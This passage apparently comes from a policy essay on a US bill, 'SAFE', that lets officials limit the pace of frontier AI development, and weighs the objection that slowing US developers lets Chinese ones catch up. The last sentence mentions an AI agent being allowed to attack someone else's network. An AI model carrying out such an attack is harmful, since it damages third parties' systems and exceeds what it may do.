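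Limits on pace are the most vulnerable to this objection. Suppose US developers are six months ahead of Chinese ones and a new law halves the US developers' speed. If Chinese developers continued at full speed, they would catch up in twelve months. Catching up could take longer, because Chinese companies that rely on distillation would have less to copy, but the lead would still shrink.

"Pacing the Frontier" called for an international effort, which would avoid this result if other countries joined and inspectors could verify what they did. SAFE lets officials impose limits but does not itself set a speed, so they could wait for such an agreement. They could also use the parts of the bill that cause little delay, such as human review of the riskiest experiments. Letting an agent attack someone else's network gives a US company no useful lead over China.
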